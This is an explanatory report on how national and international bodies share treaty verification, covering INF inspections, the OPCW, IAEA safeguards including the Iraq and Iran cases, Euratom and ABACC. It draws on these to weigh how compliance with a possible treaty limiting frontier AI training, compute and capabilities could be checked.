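# National and International Oversight in Treaties, and What It Implies for Enforcing an AI Treaty

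## What a treaty has to check, and who can do the checking

Many treaties restrict a weapon, a material or an industry, and their members need a way to tell whether the others are complying. Under mixed oversight, national authorities do some of the checking and an international body does some. Governments have set up mixed oversight for nuclear material, chemicals and aviation, among other things. Under other treaties, states check one another. No treaty limits the most capable AI systems, but researchers have begun to ask who would check compliance with one, and they draw heavily on the older arrangements for answers.

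In July 1988 a team of 24 Americans arrived at Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city about 1,000 kilometres north-east of Moscow, to watch the gates of a missile factory. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had banned the SS-20 missile, which the factory used to assemble, but the factory still made the SS-25, a legal missile with a very similar first stage. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the official US history, the two governments agreed that up to 30 American inspectors could live at the site and watch the gates around the clock for up to 13 years, but could not enter the plant. They could weigh, measure and scan railcars large enough to hold a banned missile, and eight times a year they could look inside an opened canister. Soviet engineers built dormitories for them beside the plant. Soviet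 inspectors kept a similar watch on a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. Monitoring ended at both sites on 31 May 2001, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

By contrast, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, are international civil servants who travel to chemical plants in member states and inspect them for a few days. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, puts their number at about 100. They depend on work others have already done. In 2025, Britain received five routine OPCW inspections, while a British government office collected figures from about 350 organisations and passed the results to the OPCW, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026).

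### Six tasks

Someone has to set a treaty's detailed rules, license and record the activity it covers, collect data on that activity, inspect it, judge whether there was a breach, and respond if there was. The state itself, another state, a regional body or a global body can do each of these six tasks, and the same one need not do them all, though some combinations of task and body are much rarer than others.

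A treaty text seldom settles every detail of the rules, and the details matter. At Magna, Soviet inspectors measured cargo to see whether it was big enough to be the first stage of an American Pershing II missile. In December 1989 the two governments shortened the critical length from 3.68 metres to 3.25, according to the Federation of American Scientists. European states have set such details as a regional group. In 1986, for instance, they agreed to give 42 days' notice of exercises involving more than 13,000 troops. Under the chemical weapons treaty, the members jointly list the relevant chemicals, while national regulations normally set the criteria for reporting them, according to an OPCW checklist for legislators.

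National governments do most of the licensing. Britain licensed 11 organisations in 2025 to produce, possess or use the most tightly controlled chemicals. A state can also use export licences to control what foreign buyers get. Argentina and Brazil share a regional agency that keeps accounts of their nuclear material. Global arms control bodies rarely license anything, but they keep records of what their members report.

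*Monitoring* is collecting information on what states or firms are doing. The state being monitored submits a *declaration*, a formal report of its relevant sites, materials or activities, which inspectors can then check. Other states use *national technical means*, which are their own satellites, sensors and intelligence. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, and VERTIC, a London research centre, points out that the phrase is also a euphemism for every source an intelligence service has. A regional centre in Europe also gathers and passes on military data, and the nuclear test-ban organisation has a global network of 337 monitoring facilities.

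Inspection means sending people to the site. The inspection at Votkinsk was *party-on-party inspection*, in which one treaty member inspects another and no international body takes part. The OPCW runs an *international inspectorate*, a body with its own staff and a right to inspect inside member states. The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) has its own regional inspectors, and a national regulator can send people to plants in its own country.

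Then somebody must use the information to decide whether a state is keeping its commitments, which is *verification* in the narrow sense. (UNIDIR and VERTIC use the word more broadly, to include monitoring, and admit that no authority sets the definitions.) In a treaty between two states, each side judges for itself. They can discuss disputes in a joint commission, but nobody can settle the matter if they still disagree. In larger treaties, inspectors usually report their findings to a council of member governments, where politicians and diplomats decide whether there has been a violation. One such council is the 35-nation Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities.

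*Enforcement* is the action taken against a state or firm found in breach. A national court can punish a company. A foreign government can protest, impose sanctions or leave the treaty, and some regional agreements refer cases to a regional body. The UN Security Council has the strongest enforcement powers of any global body, and its decisions bind every UN member. But any permanent member can veto a resolution, and UNIDIR and VERTIC observe that states ignore many of the resolutions that pass. The IAEA can suspend technical assistance and report a violator to the Council. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a study of five security agreements, explains that the agency cannot impose trade sanctions or use force.

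Types of inspection differ largely in whether they imply an accusation. A *routine inspection* is a scheduled or randomly selected visit to a declared site, and it implies no suspicion. Random selection saves money because inspectors visit fewer plants, yet a plant that might be inspected has nearly as much reason to comply as one that certainly will be. Inspectors can also come at short notice without accusing anyone, to leave less time for hiding things.

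A *challenge inspection* is a short-notice visit that one state demands because it suspects another of a breach. Everyone involved understands it as an accusation, so treaties regulate it closely. Under what UNIDIR and VERTIC call a "red light" rule, the inspection goes ahead unless a treaty body votes to stop it. Under a "green light" rule, it needs a vote in favour, which makes it much easier for the accused state's friends to block it. Some treaties also let the accused state refuse. The treaty on conventional forces in Europe allowed this if the state gave reasonable assurances that the site held no restricted weapons. States had made few such demands by 2003, when UNIDIR and VERTIC published their handbook, and the two organisations regarded the challenge inspection as a last resort.

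### Why the state has to legislate

A treaty is an agreement between states, but companies do most of what the Chemical Weapons Convention regulates. The OPCW cannot fine a company that owns a chemical plant or put its directors on trial. For the treaty's rules to apply to the company, the state has to write them into domestic law and enforce that law.

Article VII of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to prohibit "natural and legal persons" (people and companies) on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids the state to do. The member must back the ban with criminal penalties and extend them to its own citizens abroad. It must also tell the OPCW what laws it has passed and set up a *national authority*, the government office that carries out the treaty at home and deals with the OPCW. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site gives the article's full text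 in *Article VII National Implementation Measures*.

Britain's version is the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, which requires companies, universities and individuals who work with certain toxic chemicals to give the government the information it asks for and to let OPCW inspectors in. The inspectors' access to a British factory therefore rests on British law. Without the Act, Britain would have breached the treaty, but the factory owner might have had no legal duty to admit them.

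Not every treaty requires domestic legislation, and those that do require varying amounts. If a treaty restricts missiles held by an army, the government can simply order the army to comply. The more of the restricted activity private parties carry out, the more the government needs legislation.

### Two kinds of breach

Suppose a chemical company makes a controlled agent without a licence, or under-reports its output, while its government wants the rule kept. A national authority is well placed to catch this kind of breach by a firm because it has the licence records, can legally demand more information, and deals with the same companies every year. An international body would struggle to match that. UNIDIR and VERTIC note that continuously monitoring every chemical plant in the world would be extremely expensive, and they consider declarations, data analysis and random inspections good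 enough at a much lower cost.

Suppose that the government itself is making the agent. The national authority's staff may not know about the programme, or they may have orders to leave it out of the declaration. Either way, the declaration will be false, and domestic law will not help, because the officials who would enforce it work for the government that is breaking it.

Governments have violated treaties they had joined more than once. The Soviet Union belonged to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the work. The convention has no inspectorate, and Wasil and colleagues blame its failure to detect the programme on a lack of verification and too much reliance on self-reporting. Iran hid nuclear work that an opposition group made public in 2002. Syria used chemical weapons while a member of the treaty that bans them.

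Other states have reason to doubt even an honest national authority's report that it found no breach, because a lying government would send the same report. Outside inspection can therefore benefit a state that is complying, by giving it a way to show that it is. The IAEA describes its own verification in these terms, as assurance to other countries that a state is keeping its commitments.

An outside inspectorate can still miss violations. Iran was already under IAEA inspection in 2002, but the agency established the violations only after the opposition group had publicly revealed where to look. Inspectors who visit declared sites are good at checking what the government has declared about them. Anything the government leaves out of its declaration is much harder to find, and defectors, luck and other states' intelligence have all helped.

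The distinction between the two kinds of breach is also not always clear. A government may knowingly let a favoured company cheat, which for the other treaty members is a breach by the government. Or a government may want to enforce the rule but lack the staff or courts to do so. Exposing the breach does little good in that case, because the state needs help.

### What an AI treaty might restrict

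*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) sorts possible AI agreements into five types. States could transfer knowledge to one another, transfer resources such as chips, pool resources in a joint project, prepare together for AI emergencies, or regulate AI development and use under shared rules. An agreement to regulate AI would probably cover *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. It might restrict any of four things, and each would need a different kind of evidence.

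One thing a treaty has to check is large training runs. States could agree on a *training threshold*, an amount of computation above which a developer needs permission or must stop. It would be measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Large runs are hard to hide completely. When Harack and colleagues wrote in 2025, creating the largest models took tens of thousands of advanced chips, hundreds of millions of dollars, and enough buildings and electricity to house and run the chips. Modifying a published model, however, could cost only thousands of dollars and leave almost no trace. Developers can also spread one run across several data centres, so an inspector who checks a single building may see only a fraction of it.

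A treaty could instead restrict the chips. *Compute*, the processing power used to train and run AI, comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. Harack and colleagues favour controlling compute because chips are physical objects, whereas the other main inputs, data and algorithms, are easy to copy and hide.

States might also want to forbid dangerous capabilities, such as skill at attacking computer networks. Inspectors could not check for these by counting. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast the problem with chemical inspection, because sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use, while the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Somebody would have to test the system and then judge whether its capabilities are dangerous. If a treaty banned the deployment of untested systems, a checker would also need to know that the system in use is the same one that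 passed.

It is uncertain how much of this anyone could verify. Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but could after about five years of serious effort. They expect verification for AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even then.

Either a company or a government could breach such a treaty. Companies build most frontier systems, and one of them might exceed a threshold that its government wanted to uphold. A government might also run a secret project, or quietly encourage a leading domestic company to exceed the threshold. Several countries already have an *AI safety institute*, a government body that tests advanced systems, which could serve as a national authority. It could deal with a company's breach, but other states would have little reason to trust what it reported about its own government.

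One possible answer is *jurisdictional certification*, in which an international body approves a country's regulatory system and that country oversees the individual firms. Harack and colleagues class this as indirect verification. In direct verification, another state or an international body examines the activity itself. They expect a state to prefer direct verification when it is checking others, because the information is more reliable. For its own laboratories, the state is likely to prefer indirect verification, which keeps outsiders further from its secrets.

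## Nuclear safeguards and the division between states and the IAEA

The IAEA combines direct and indirect verification. Each state keeps accounts of its own nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors check the accounts and measure some of the material themselves. These checks, known as *safeguards*, are based on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968. All its members except the five recognised nuclear-weapon states promise not to make nuclear weapons and agree to let the IAEA verify that they are not diverting material from peaceful uses.

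The agency negotiates a *comprehensive safeguards agreement* with each of these states, using as a template the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153. The agreement is called comprehensive because it covers all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities. The main exception is mining and ore processing.

### Who counts what

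Counting nuclear material begins at the plant, which the operator divides into *material balance areas*, zones where staff can measure the material that enters, leaves or stays. Staff record every transfer and periodically measure everything on hand to produce a *physical inventory*.

The state must "establish and maintain a system of accounting for and control of" this material. A nuclear regulator usually runs the system and acts as the national authority. It checks the operators' work, arranges access for inspectors and reports to the IAEA in Vienna. Its first report lists all the nuclear material in the country. After that, the state has 30 days from the end of each month to report changes, and 30 days from each physical inventory to report the result. It must also send in the design of a new facility before any nuclear material arrives there, so that the agency can decide where to measure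 and where to put cameras. (In the European Union and in Argentina and Brazil, regional inspectorates share in this work.)

Inspectors then compare the state's reports with the plant's records, and the records with the material. They can make their own measurements, test the instruments, install cameras, put seals on containers, watch the operator take samples, and ask for duplicate samples. They cannot operate the plant's equipment or give orders to its staff, so they have to request any operation they need, such as opening a valve.

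INFCIRC/153 requires the IAEA to "make full use" of the state's system of accounting and control and to avoid "unnecessary duplication" of its work. But the agency must also make independent measurements and observations rather than simply accept the state's figures. How often inspectors visit depends partly on the quality of the national system, including whether the people who run it are independent of the plant operators. A state with good accounts can therefore expect fewer inspections, which saves money for both the state and the agency, although good accounts are stronger evidence that a state is competent than that it is honest.

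The template also protects the state from too much inspection. It caps routine inspection of a reactor at 50 days of one inspector's time. For a plant that handles plutonium, the cap is never lower than 450 days. The agency normally gives between 24 hours' and a week's notice, but it can make some routine visits unannounced, chosen at random. Governments can reject individual inspectors and send officials to accompany the ones they accept. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board of Governors.

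### A material balance for a large plant

Inspectors look first at the gap between what the records show and what is physically there, called *material unaccounted for* (MUF). The US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* gives the equation as

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

where PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the stock that staff measure at the end. At a site that holds only countable items, such as a reactor with its fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero, and any other figure means that something is wrong. Plants that handle powders, liquids or gases almost never get zero, because every measurement has some error and some material sticks to the equipment.

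Take a large reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Suppose it begins the year with 400 kg of plutonium, takes in 7,500 kg and sends out 7,450 kg. There should be 450 kg left, but staff find 420 kg:

MUF = (400 + 7,500 − 7,450) − 420 = 30 kg

The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines a *significant quantity* of plutonium as 8 kg, roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb, allowing for processing losses. The missing 30 kg is nearly four times that, but it may be only measurement error. The glossary puts the expected error (one standard deviation) in a plutonium reprocessing plant's accounts at 1 per cent. For 7,500 kg, that is 75 kg, so a gap of 30 kg is unremarkable.

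How much plutonium would have to disappear before the accounts revealed it? Marvin Miller, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked this out in 1990 for a plant of this size, the one at Rokkasho in Japan. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists went back over the calculation 15 years later, in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005). The formula is

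E = 3.29 × σ × A

where A is the amount of plutonium that passes through between physical inventories, σ is the relative measurement error, and E is the smallest loss that inspectors can expect to detect. The 3.29 comes from two requirements. An honest plant should set off a false alarm only 5 per cent of the time, which puts the alarm level 1.645 standard deviations above zero, at about 123 kg. A real loss should set off the alarm 95 per cent of the time, and for that it has to be another 1.645 standard deviations larger. Miller's answer was 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities.

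If the plant's managers took 8 kg in a year, the alarm would go off about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent if they took nothing. Inspectors could catch them reliably from the books alone only if the operator cut the measurement error from 1 per cent to about 0.03 per cent.

Taking inventory more often helps, because less plutonium passes through between inventories. With monthly inventories and the same percentage error, E falls to about 20 kg, which is still more than two significant quantities. Operators dislike stopping a plant every month, so some use *near real time accountancy*, in which they keep running estimates of the material inside the equipment. Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, had such a system. Lyman recounts that in 2004–05 a pipe there leaked a solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium, and about eight months passed before anyone noticed the discrepancy,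 even though nobody was trying to hide the leak. The plant's accountants did notice it before the safety staff.

Discrepancies can also take years to resolve. By 1994 a plant making plutonium fuel at Tokai in Japan had about 69 kg of plutonium unaccounted for. The operator thought it was stuck inside the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium, but its instruments could measure this residue only to within about 15 per cent. The IAEA wanted the gloveboxes cut open, and the operator refused until a Washington pressure group made the dispute public. It then took two years and $100 million to bring the figure below 10 kg. In 2005 Britain's Sellafield site reported nearly 30 kg of plutonium unaccounted for. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Plant Can't Account for 66 Pounds of Plutonium*, the UK Atomic Energy Authority said that this was within international standards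 and that there was no evidence of a real loss. That may well be right, but the accounts could not have proved that no plutonium was lost.

Cameras and seals make up for some of this weakness. If a seal on a cask is intact, inspectors need not remeasure the contents, and a camera may record a movement of material that is missing from the accounts. Inspectors also check that a plant's pipes and tanks match the design that the state submitted. INFCIRC/153 calls such methods "important complementary measures" to accounting. Inspectors rely heavily on them at a big reprocessing plant, and a government that removes the cameras can weaken safeguards more than one that sends its reports late.

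### Iraq's undeclared sites

These methods apply only to material and places the agency knows about. Iraq had a comprehensive agreement in the 1980s, and inspectors found nothing to report at its declared sites. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council discovered a secret nuclear weapons programme. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that IAEA inspectors visited regularly, in buildings they had no routine right to enter.

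Iraq's agreement covered all the nuclear material in the country's peaceful activities, whether or not Iraq had declared it, but the procedures limited what inspectors could check. Under INFCIRC/153, routine inspectors may see only the records and agreed "strategic points" in declared facilities. The agency can ask for a special inspection elsewhere if it thinks the state's information is inadequate, but it must first consult the state, and it gets the extra access "in agreement with the State". The agency therefore needs grounds for suspicion before it can ask, and a government that is hiding something has a strong incentive to contest the request.

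Iraq's national accounting system also could not expose a breach by the government that ran it. The IAEA had been checking Iraq's figures, and those for the declared material were correct.

### The Additional Protocol and intelligence

According to an IAEA account of the reforms that followed, the agency could adopt some under its existing agreements but needed new legal authority for others. The Board of Governors approved the text for these others in May 1997 as the Model Additional Protocol, a supplement that each state can choose to sign.

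A state that has the protocol in force must report much more than its nuclear material. It must declare research on enrichment and reprocessing even if the research uses no nuclear material, the buildings on nuclear sites, and exports of specialised equipment. It must also declare large exports of some ordinary-sounding goods, such as more than 30 tonnes of very pure graphite to one country within a year, because graphite can be used in a reactor that makes plutonium. Inspectors can visit places beyond the strategic points at short notice and take swabs, which can pick up traces of uranium or plutonium long after the material is gone. The agency can then compare all this information and look for inconsistencies, such as imported equipment that no declared plant would use.

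These powers make a hidden programme harder to run, but they don't guarantee that anyone will find it, because inspectors still need some idea of where to look. Lyman noted in 2005 that the agency's head of safeguards had conceded that detection wasn't guaranteed.

The IAEA often learns where to inspect from the intelligence services of member states. In 1993 it used American satellite photographs to press for a special inspection of two sites in North Korea that it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste, but North Korea refused. Commercial satellites have since made the IAEA somewhat less dependent on intelligence from states. It now buys thousands of satellite images a year, but it still cannot intercept telephone calls or recruit defectors.

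Intelligence from states is difficult for an international body to use as evidence. The state that supplies it may be wrong, or may want the accused state to look guilty. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that documents it had received from the United States, purporting to show that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger, were forgeries. The agency therefore needs to check a tip against its own samples, records and visits before relying on it. The supplying state also usually wants to keep its methods secret, which may prevent the agency from showing the accused government the document it is supposed to answer.

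The confidentiality rules in INFCIRC/153 also bar the agency from giving any state, organisation or person the information it obtains through safeguards. It can share specific details with the Board and with staff who need them, and the Board can publish summaries if the states concerned agree. A government that gives the agency intelligence is therefore not entitled to safeguards information in return. Without such a rule, states would have good reason to treat inspectors as spies for their rivals, and Iran has made that complaint even with the rule in place.

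### A year of inspections

The IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states in 2025, according to agency figures in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. In 2024 the IAEA counted over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations where it had done such work.

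Inspectors spent more than 14,000 calendar days at these places in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That is an average of about 38 inspectors on site worldwide each day. The agency can manage with so few because operators and national authorities do the daily counting, and because cameras and seals keep working after the inspectors leave. Each IAEA member also pays for its own duties under its agreement, while the agency pays for any extra measurements and samples that its inspectors request.

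The agency can conclude more about some states than others. Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025) reports that 182 of the states under safeguards in 2024 had comprehensive agreements, and 137 of those also had an Additional Protocol in force. For 75 of the 137, the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use, having also found no sign of undeclared material or activities. For another 61, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether there was anything undeclared. Iraq had shown that checking only declared material can miss a secret program, yet nearly three decades after the Board approved the protocol, fewer than half of the states under safeguards had received the stronger conclusion.

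The IAEA (2025) reports that it drew no conclusion about 15 of the 190 states. It has stopped drawing conclusions for states that still use the original version of a simplified agreement meant for countries with very little nuclear material. The Board revised the agreement in 2005, but some governments have never adopted the change, and the old terms give the agency too little information to reach a conclusion.

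### The states that are largely exempt

INFCIRC/153 is a template for non-nuclear-weapon states only. The NPT lets its five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons, so the IAEA has no ban on making weapons to verify there. Each has made a voluntary agreement that opens some civilian sites to the agency. Britain renewed its agreement as it prepared to leave the European Union (UK Government, 2018). Under it, Britain accepts safeguards "subject to exclusions for national security reasons only" and decides what those reasons are. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT and accept safeguards only on particular facilities or items.

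The comprehensive agreements also have a smaller gap. A non-nuclear-weapon state may withdraw material from safeguards for a military purpose other than explosives, such as submarine fuel. It must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material, but it does not have to reveal classified details of the use.

The IAEA's record therefore comes almost entirely from checking states that had already agreed not to have nuclear weapons. But the "IAEA for AI" that some have proposed would most need to inspect the leading AI powers, and two of them, the United States and China, have never accepted comprehensive IAEA safeguards.

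### From the Board to the Security Council

The Director General passes the inspectors' findings to the Board, which decides whether a state has broken its agreement. If the Board thinks an action is urgent, it can call on the state to take it at once, even during a dispute about it.

The Board can report a state to the Security Council without finding that it diverted nuclear material. Under paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153, it is enough that the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". A state therefore cannot avoid being reported simply by keeping inspectors out and then pointing to their lack of proof. Before reporting a state, the Board must give it "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure the Board. The state cannot take the Board's finding to arbitration, although it can do so with most other disputes under the agreement.

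After the referral, the next step depends on the Council, and the process can be slow. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, three years after an opposition group had exposed its hidden nuclear work, and reported it to the Council in February 2006. The Council imposed its first sanctions that December. Part of the delay was deliberate, because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran and wanted to keep the case at the IAEA while there was a chance of a deal.

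### Iran since 2025

Iran has a standard safeguards agreement, which obliges it to run a national accounting system. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. In November 2024 the IAEA's Board asked for a full assessment of Iran's past work, based on "all information available". In the resulting report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency said Iran had never credibly explained undeclared nuclear material and activities at three places, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. It had taken the agency over twenty years to judge that these belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s.

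On 12 June 2025 the Board again declared Iran in non-compliance. Israel began bombing the next day, and the United States later joined. According to the Associated Press, in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the strikes began, but cancelled the trip. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is, or whether it contains nuclear material.

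Iran then passed a law that put conditions on its cooperation. The U.S. Government's *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the Board in September called these conditions "undue". The IAEA replied that nothing allowed Iran to suspend the safeguards agreement, and asked for a special report on its enriched uranium. Iran and the IAEA signed an arrangement on 9 September. Director General Rafael Grossi said in an IAEA statement to the Board that by November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites but had not seen the bombed ones. By then, the Security Council's earlier sanctions resolutions were also back in force.

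The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. An interim peace accord followed in June, and the two sides immediately disagreed about its terms on inspections. An Iranian deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to give inspectors access. Two days later, Grossi insisted that the accord required it, Kelly (2026) reported in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*. In October, Grossi told the Security Council that access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

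At the Board's meeting in November, Grossi reported that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said no technical obstacle kept inspectors away. Iran's ambassador replied that blaming Iran confused the victim with the aggressor, according to Iranian state television (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Iran says it will resume full safeguards when conditions permit, but not while the American president is threatening to attack its nuclear sites. It has also complained to the agency about a US offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and demanded that safeguards information stay confidential.

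The case is an imperfect test of what happens when a state simply refuses access, because two other states bombed the sites the IAEA wants to inspect, and one of them has a permanent seat on the Security Council. But Iran had a long record of concealment before the bombing, and an inspectorate would have been in much the same position if Iran had refused access for some other reason. The agency can report that it cannot verify Iran's material, and it has done so repeatedly. The Board has already found non-compliance and sanctions are already in force, so any further pressure has to come from other governments.

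Before the war, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. If all of it was at 60 per cent, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA counts 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as a significant quantity, so the stock would be enough for about ten bombs, which is also Grossi's figure. Under IAEA guidelines cited by the Associated Press, inspectors should verify such material every month. By November 2026, they had not been able to check it for 17 months, and Iran had not told them where it was.

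## Regional nuclear inspectorates in Europe and South America

In most countries, including Iran, the IAEA works directly with a national authority. In the European Union, and in Argentina and Brazil, a regional inspectorate also checks nuclear plants with its own staff. The European Commission runs Europe's inspectorate, Euratom, which can give orders to companies. Argentina and Brazil, once rivals, share the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), and inspectors from each country check the other's plants.

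### Euratom's powers over companies

Six states founded Euratom in 1957, eleven years before the NPT, and its inspectors have a slightly different task from the IAEA's. The European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) requires the Commission to satisfy itself that nuclear materials "are not diverted from their intended uses as declared by the users". A company that declared uranium as reactor fuel and used it for something else would break this rule even if nobody was making a bomb. Material for defence is exempt, so Euratom does not inspect the plutonium in French warheads.

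European law requires operators to send their plant designs and accounts to the Commission. The current rules, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025), apply to "any person or undertaking" that runs a nuclear installation. National parliaments don't have to pass an act for the rules to apply, whereas Britain's had to pass one to let OPCW inspectors into its factories.

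Euratom inspectors may enter "at all times" and see any place, record or employee connected with the nuclear material. A government can send officials along, but they must not slow the inspection. If someone refuses entry, the Commission asks the President of the EU's Court of Justice for an order, and the President has three days to decide. In an emergency, the Commission can issue the order itself and get the court's approval afterwards. Once an order is issued, national authorities must get the inspectors in.

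The Commission can also punish a company by issuing a warning, withdrawing financial or technical help, putting the company under outside management for up to four months, or taking away its nuclear material. The IAEA has none of these powers over companies, and Euratom has them only because its members already accept a common court.

In February 2006 the Commission imposed the mildest of these penalties on the operator of Sellafield, the British site where the Thorp leak had gone unnoticed for months. It found that the site's accounting and reporting broke the treaty, but not that anyone had lost or diverted material (European Commission, 2006). The Commission repealed the decision in August 2009, according to its Polish-language summary, *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 3 sierpnia 2009 r* (2010).

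For the IAEA's purposes, Euratom does the accounting that a national authority does elsewhere. The UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill Fact Sheet* (2018) describes one advantage of regional accounting. When a plant in one member state reports a shipment to a plant in another, Euratom's computers check that the second plant has reported receiving it, whereas a national authority would see only its own plant's report.

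### Two inspectorates at one plant

Euratom's members without nuclear weapons also had to accept IAEA safeguards when they joined the NPT. Their agreement with the IAEA, in force since 1977, includes the usual rule against needless duplication, but both organisations sent inspectors. At some plants IAEA inspectors observed Euratom's, and at others the two worked as a joint team.

*Safeguards in the European Union*, a 1995 article by the IAEA safeguards officials Thorstensen and Chitumbo, describes wasteful duplication between the IAEA and Euratom. In 1990 the IAEA took more than 300 samples in Euratom countries, and Euratom probably took at least as many. Each organisation sent its samples to its own laboratory, although about half the total would have been enough. The two were also developing separate video surveillance systems. According to *How Euratom evaluates five years new partnership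 approach IAEA* (1997), a joint review in 1991, the year inspectors discovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme, found that inspections in the EU took far more effort than those elsewhere, "thus wasting IAEA resources".

In April 1992 the IAEA and Euratom signed the *New Partnership Approach*. Under its main rule, "one job, one person", an inspector from either organisation could do a task for both, with quality checks so that each could rely on the result. They also agreed to share laboratories and equipment. At an ordinary power reactor, for example, one inspector from either organisation could make the quarterly visits between annual inventories. A Euratom inspector could install or remove a sealed camera for the IAEA, and a device on the camera would show where it had been. Staff from both organisations would then review the pictures together in Luxembourg.

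Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, told his Board that he would accept a partnership but not a "delegation of our safeguards tasks". The agency had to see enough to reach its own conclusions. Thorstensen and Chitumbo give these figures for its effort, in person-days (one inspector working for one day) per year:

| Where | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uranium fuel plant in Germany | 450 | 65 |
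| First plant making plutonium-bearing fuel | 650 | 330 |
| Second plant making plutonium-bearing fuel | 410 | 290 |
| All Euratom states without nuclear weapons | about 3,000 | about 1,200 |

The total fell by 60 per cent, but the new approach did not cause all of the drop. Two large facilities had shut down, and the first of the plutonium fuel plants was not fully operating. Thorstensen and Chitumbo do not separate these effects. The German plant is better evidence, because they attribute its savings to fewer visits and to sending one inspector instead of several. The IAEA used some of the saved time for work in the newly independent states of the former Soviet Union.

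Inspections became lighter again under the IAEA's *Agreement Reached on Integrated Safeguards in European Union* (2010), which let the agency adapt its checks to states where it was confident that nuclear work was peaceful. In 2016 Euratom had more than 130 inspectors, who still made about 60 per cent of their 1,167 visits jointly with the IAEA.

### How Argentina and Brazil came to inspect each other

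Military governments ran Argentina and Brazil in the 1970s. Both countries refused to join the NPT, which they thought unfair to states without nuclear weapons, and developed nuclear technology outside international safeguards. Brazil began a covert weapons programme in 1975, according to Arms Control Today's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005). Argentina secretly built a uranium enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia, and announced it in 1983.

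Relations between Argentina and Brazil improved well before inspections began. The two governments settled a dispute over river dams in 1979 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980. Civilians returned to power in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985. Brazil's president visited Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1987, and Argentina's president visited a Brazilian enrichment site the next year. Brazil gave up its weapons programme in the late 1980s, and its 1988 constitution allows only peaceful nuclear activities. In September 1990 President Fernando Collor threw a spadeful of lime into a shaft that the armed forces had dug for nuclear tests.

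Two months later, the governments announced a common accounting system and began inspecting each other, according to a chronology in Nuclear Engineering International. A treaty of July 1991 set up ABACC. The treaty came into force on 12 December that year, and the next day the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed the *Quadripartite Agreement*, which put both countries under full IAEA safeguards when it took effect in 1994. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, so both had accepted comprehensive inspections before joining the treaty that normally requires them.

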